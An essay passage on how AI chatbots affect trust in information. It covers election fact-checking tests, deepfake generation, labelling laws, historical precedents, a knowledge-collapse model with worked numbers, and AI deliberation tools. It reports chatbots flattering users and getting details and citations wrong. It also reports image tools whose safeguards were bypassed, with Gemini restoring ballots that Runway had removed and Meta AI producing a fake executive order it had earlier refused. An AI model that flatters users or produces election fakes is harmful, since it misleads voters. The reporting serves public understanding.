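### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Most Americans who used chatbots for information about the midterms used them to check things they had heard elsewhere. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how well six chatbots do this. The testers drew on the social media feeds of real election deniers and asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Every chatbot rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the testers pressed it.

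Norden had expected worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. He told Hendrix that the chatbots were still flattering, and often praised the user's patriotism before presenting the facts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the news-rating company NewsGuard, also found that popular chatbots mostly disputed false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, but still most of the time.

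The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center's tests contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that a separate study by Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections.

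Many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down. Norden does not know how chatbots will respond if agencies they treat as reliable begin to publish false information. Chatbots can pass on honest institutions' findings to people who would never read them, but they are a poor substitute for institutions that stop producing those findings.

Chatbots did much worse with images. When the testers asked whether AI-made fakes were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. Some credited the fakes to real photographers. The testers used only fakes, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would call a genuine photograph fake, a mistake that would help a liar dismiss real evidence.

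The fakes were also easy to make. Every tool the Brennan Center tried produced convincing false material, such as a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some safeguards were easy to bypass. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put them back when asked.

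The testers repeated the image requests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now responded with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

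### Do labels help?

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring labels. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The United States has almost no federal law on the subject. Many states require disclosure on potentially deceptive political deepfakes but have looser rules for satire, so campaigns can dispute whether an ad counts as satire. When New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an unlabelled AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor, the candidate called it satire.

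California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies to put hidden data in the images their tools generate, showing that AI made them, and to offer the public free detection tools. However, the law does not require one company's detection tool to read another's hidden data. The Brennan Center retested chatbots after the law took effect and found that most do not check for this data (Ahmed 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

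Labels that people do see can still mislead them. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as when the label said "false". Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when only some false headlines carry warnings, people find the unmarked ones more believable.

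Labels on fakes also depend on the forger's cooperation, since anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them off. Marking genuine recordings avoids this problem. A camera can add a digital signature to a file at the time of recording, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the file. California's law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer this kind of marking from 2028. In the bribe example, a signature that forgers could not copy would make the viewer almost certain again. But many real recordings will have no signature, including some from whistleblowers who remove it to protect themselves. A guilty politician could then cite the missing signature as evidence that a real recording is fake.

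## Could a society recover what it had lost?

People have faced waves of easy-to-produce falsehoods before, and they often ended up with better sources of information than they started with. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that the history of doctored photographs offers precedents for deepfakes, and that deepfakes are much less worrying when we consider the social norms behind people's trust in recordings. For instance, if editors expect to be ruined for printing a faked picture, readers have a reason to trust the pictures they print, however easy faking becomes.

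### What earlier recoveries took

Gutenberg was printing books by the 1450s. Within a century, printed pamphlets had spread the arguments of the Reformation, and much religious abuse, across Europe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts early printing as a plausible contributor to the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), which killed millions. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665 and gave readers a regular way to see who had found what and to check it. On that dating, Europeans took about two centuries to build good checks on what they printed. They never recovered their religious agreement, but they learned to run states whose people disagreed about religion. A society can apparently regain the ability to govern itself without regaining all its shared beliefs.

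American newspapers changed faster. In 1870, 89% of the political dailies in large US cities openly sided with a party, according to *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006). By 1920, 62% called themselves independent, or 40% excluding those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

Newspaper coverage of two scandals shows the change. In 1872 the news broke that Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, had bribed congressmen. Many Republican papers left out the early reports, and when they did mention the story they attacked the accusers. The *Albany Evening Journal* called it a libel "invented by knaves", an early example of the liar's dividend. In the 1920s, when a Republican cabinet member took bribes for oil leases in the Teapot Dome affair, some papers still suppressed stories, but Republican papers no longer attacked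 the accusers' characters. Most city dwellers could also read about the affair in an independent paper.

Gentzkow and colleagues attribute much of this to financial incentives. As paper and printing became cheaper and cities grew, an owner who misled readers lost more in sales than a political party could offer in return. Independent papers gained readers fastest in the cities that grew most.

That can't be the full explanation, though. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, found that coverage became less partisan gradually over the whole century, with nearly as much change after 1920 as before. Population, wealth, the arrival of radio and television, and the closeness of elections explain only part of the decline in partisanship, so a government trying to repeat this recovery would not know exactly what to copy.

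Hirano and Snyder also found no sign that newspaper coverage became more partisan again between 1980 and 2018. Yet Americans' trust in the mass media fell steeply over roughly the same years. Newspapers are only one part of the media, but the contrast suggests a society could repair its news sources and still not get people to trust them.

First World War propaganda did harm that lasted well beyond the war. Governments and newspapers on all sides spread atrocity stories, some true, some exaggerated and some invented. Bruendel (2014), in *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda*, argues that this mixture of real crimes and excessive propaganda made it harder for people to make peace in their minds afterwards. In 1917 British papers reported that Germans were boiling down soldiers' corpses for fat, and the British government did not disown the story until 1925. Many American journalists were ashamed of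 their part in wartime propaganda and spent the following decade drawing up professional standards and resisting publicity agents.

Their reforms came too late to prevent one of the worst effects. In 1944 *The Christian Century*, an American Protestant magazine, doubted reports from the newly liberated Majdanek death camp because they resembled the corpse story. Even a temporary loss of trust can do permanent harm if people disbelieve a true report at a critical time.

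These cases offer only limited reassurance. Reliable news was already scarce before the printers and the party newspapers, so the later improvement was closer to building a reliable system for the first time than to recovering one. And no historian could record a failure that ended humanity, so the record would contain only recoveries whether the danger was small or large.

### Does interconnection change the odds?

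Kasirzadeh responds to such precedents by arguing that the modern world is more tightly connected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere. Unlike earlier collapses, a collapse in one sector or country could now spread worldwide.

The pandemic is an awkward example for her, because the same connections that quickly spread the virus also sped up the response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December British regulators had authorised a vaccine that a German and an American company had developed together.

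Her reply is more convincing as a point about outside help. French authors banned by royal censors could publish in Amsterdam. West Germans rebuilt their press and courts after 1945 under occupying powers whose own press and courts still worked. If every country lost its reliable institutions at about the same time, none could help another.

How much this matters depends on how closely the failures are linked. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of losing the ability to govern themselves. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten countries fail is one in ten billion. If they are so closely linked that either all ten fail or none does, the chance is 10%.

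Jedlička gives reasons to expect something looser than the second case. The European Union, the United States and China have different laws and institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds, so he expects their paths to diverge. He also objects that Kasirzadeh models only feedback that makes the harm worse. People notice the harm and organise against it, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 when they went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. But he thinks resistance could also turn into serious conflict between those who depend on AI and those it has displaced. That conflict could begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people expect them.

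AI could also tie countries together more closely than trade or travel does, if most of the world relies on the same few assistants. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI system that trains on what people believe and feeds a summary back to them. In their model, separate systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. If the model is right, governments could reduce the danger Kasirzadeh describes by keeping several independent sources of AI advice, without cutting the other links between countries.

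### How a loss could become permanent

None of this explains why survivors would be unable to rebuild. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the clearest account of an obstacle to rebuilding, and its account involves no disaster.

When a doctor works through a difficult case, for example, she learns what is wrong with her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows about the disease. She benefits from the diagnosis, but the added knowledge mostly helps other doctors, so she has almost no private reason to produce it.

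Accurate AI advice tells a doctor what is wrong with a patient, which leaves her less reason to work it out herself. At first her decisions improve. But the profession then adds less to its general knowledge, and what it already knows goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. A finding about one patient is of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease, so as general knowledge declines, doctors gain even less from working cases out themselves. In the worst case, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, general knowledge disappears and even accurate AI advice becomes useless.

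Whether the decline goes that far depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to stop it shrinking is proportional to X². The effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε, the elasticity of effort, is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If ε is greater than 4, the exponent is greater than 2, so as X falls, effort falls faster than the amount needed and the remaining knowledge is lost. If ε is less than 4, even a tiny stock grows back.

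With an elasticity above 4, a community can therefore have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point between them. Above a certain accuracy, the state with plenty of knowledge no longer exists, and the community loses its general knowledge however much it started with.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why the timing of a rescue matters. Shared knowledge G starts at 1. Each period it becomes 0.8G + 0.2e, where e is 1 if people try to learn and 0 if they don't. They try only if G(1 − a) is at least 0.3, where a is the accuracy of AI advice.

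Without AI, people make the effort and G stays at 1. If AI with an accuracy of 0.8 becomes available, the reward for effort drops to 0.2, people stop making it, and G falls by a fifth each period.

| Periods without effort | Shared knowledge G | Highest AI accuracy at which effort resumes (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
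| 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.26 | none |

If a regulator cuts the accuracy of AI advice to 0.4 after three periods, people start learning again and G climbs back towards 1. After four periods, the same cut fails. The regulator would have to halt AI advice altogether (a = 0) for one period, which raises G to 0.53, before allowing an accuracy of 0.4. After six periods, even a halt fails, because people know too little for effort to be worthwhile.

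Acemoglu and colleagues derive a similar policy from the full model, in which effort falls gradually rather than stopping all at once. The regulator first suppresses AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limits the accuracy of the advice if it is above the best level for society. This too works only if knowledge is still above a minimum level when the suppression begins.

### Is the trap real?

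Some evidence supports the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, in which case some of the knowledge still exists where researchers can't count it.

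Kallel and El Louadi's main criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the whole result depends. It probably varies a great deal. A surgeon has to pass exams and can lose her licence, so she will keep learning even if an AI system answers most of her questions. A hobbyist who only wants a program to run may stop learning at once. Collapse might therefore threaten only some fields. An elasticity above 4 also seems high, since it means a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than a third.

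They also doubt that the proposed cure would work, because no company wants to make its own product less accurate and governments would struggle to enforce a limit across borders. They would rather strengthen universities, open archives and professional bodies, which pool what people learn. In the original model, better pooling always helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. When a community is already large, each tenfold increase in pooling raises the accuracy the community can tolerate by only about the same amount.

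They also object that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions biologists everywhere can use. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an extension in which AI produces some general knowledge by itself. The state with no knowledge then disappears, but a community can still get stuck with very little, and more accurate advice still reduces human effort. In the invented example, if AI added 0.1 to G each period, G would never fall below 0.5, and cutting the accuracy to 0.4 would always work.

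AI has been adding to general knowledge in mathematics for some years, and at least some of its results prompt people to do more work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind system that in 2022 found faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers behind much of computing. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, improved on one of its methods.

We would most expect AI to produce new knowledge in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues single out formal proof checking as a setting where AI can create real novelty, and warn that systems trained on their own output can get worse where nothing checks it. No program can check in the same way whether a minister took a bribe or why a town's hospital closed. People have to go and find out, so AI's successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it can supply the kind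 of knowledge self-government needs most.

The model is about knowledge and does not cover trust or democracy. Nobody in it lies, everybody believes the shared record, and there are no leaders to replace. In a political version, citizens might let an assistant follow local politics for them, fewer people would read or pay for local reporting, and the assistant would soon have little left to summarise. That mechanism seems plausible to me, but it would need its own model and evidence.

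People may also understand the problem and be unable to do anything about it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI systems take over work, culture and administration, institutions will depend less on people and slowly stop serving their interests. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep some of them content. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, citizens could agree on every fact and still have no way to force a change. Jedlička thinks people would resist earlier and harder than Kulveit and colleagues expect. The outcome may depend on whether people act while employers and governments still need them.

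### Using AI for repair

AI might also help people rebuild trust and a shared set of facts. Chatbots have already talked some believers out of conspiracy theories in one-on-one conversations. Governing a country also requires groups to reach agreement, and Google DeepMind researchers built a system to help with this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

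*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes a system that writes group statements on questions of public policy. Each member of a small group first writes down their opinion. A language model drafts several statements the group might endorse, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by a simulated vote. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

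More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members tended to agree more after the process. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

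The 56% preference for the machine over human mediators is modest, but the machine can serve thousands of groups at once. Its larger weakness is that it doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a shared false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it. The participants had also agreed to a civil exercise with strangers, and people don't behave that way during a bank run.

Later trials have involved real decisions. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens online, in small groups with an automated facilitator, to discuss how to handle false information, including scam advertisements that used deepfakes. That summer the legislature passed a law that required platforms to check who pays for their advertisements. The scams were already a public grievance, so the law might have passed anyway.

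In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's proposals. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results, which included many proposals that almost everyone supported. This shows that AI can help a city hear from thousands of residents. But these residents chose to take part, and they were discussing local improvements, on which neighbours of different parties often agree anyway.

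Proposals go much further than the trials. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook whose contributors want AI to check facts during a debate, point out contradictions, track unresolved disagreements, and help people who lack political vocabulary turn their experience into arguments. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes AI systems whose claims others can test, records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. If these sanctuaries kept people practised at finding things out for themselves, they would preserve the effort that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar fear will be lost.

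Nobody has yet shown that such tools can restore trust across a whole country, or that their effects survive a hostile campaign. The tools also depend on some of the trust they are meant to rebuild. People who think the government or a technology company has rigged the mediator will stay away, and a divided society may need their agreement most.
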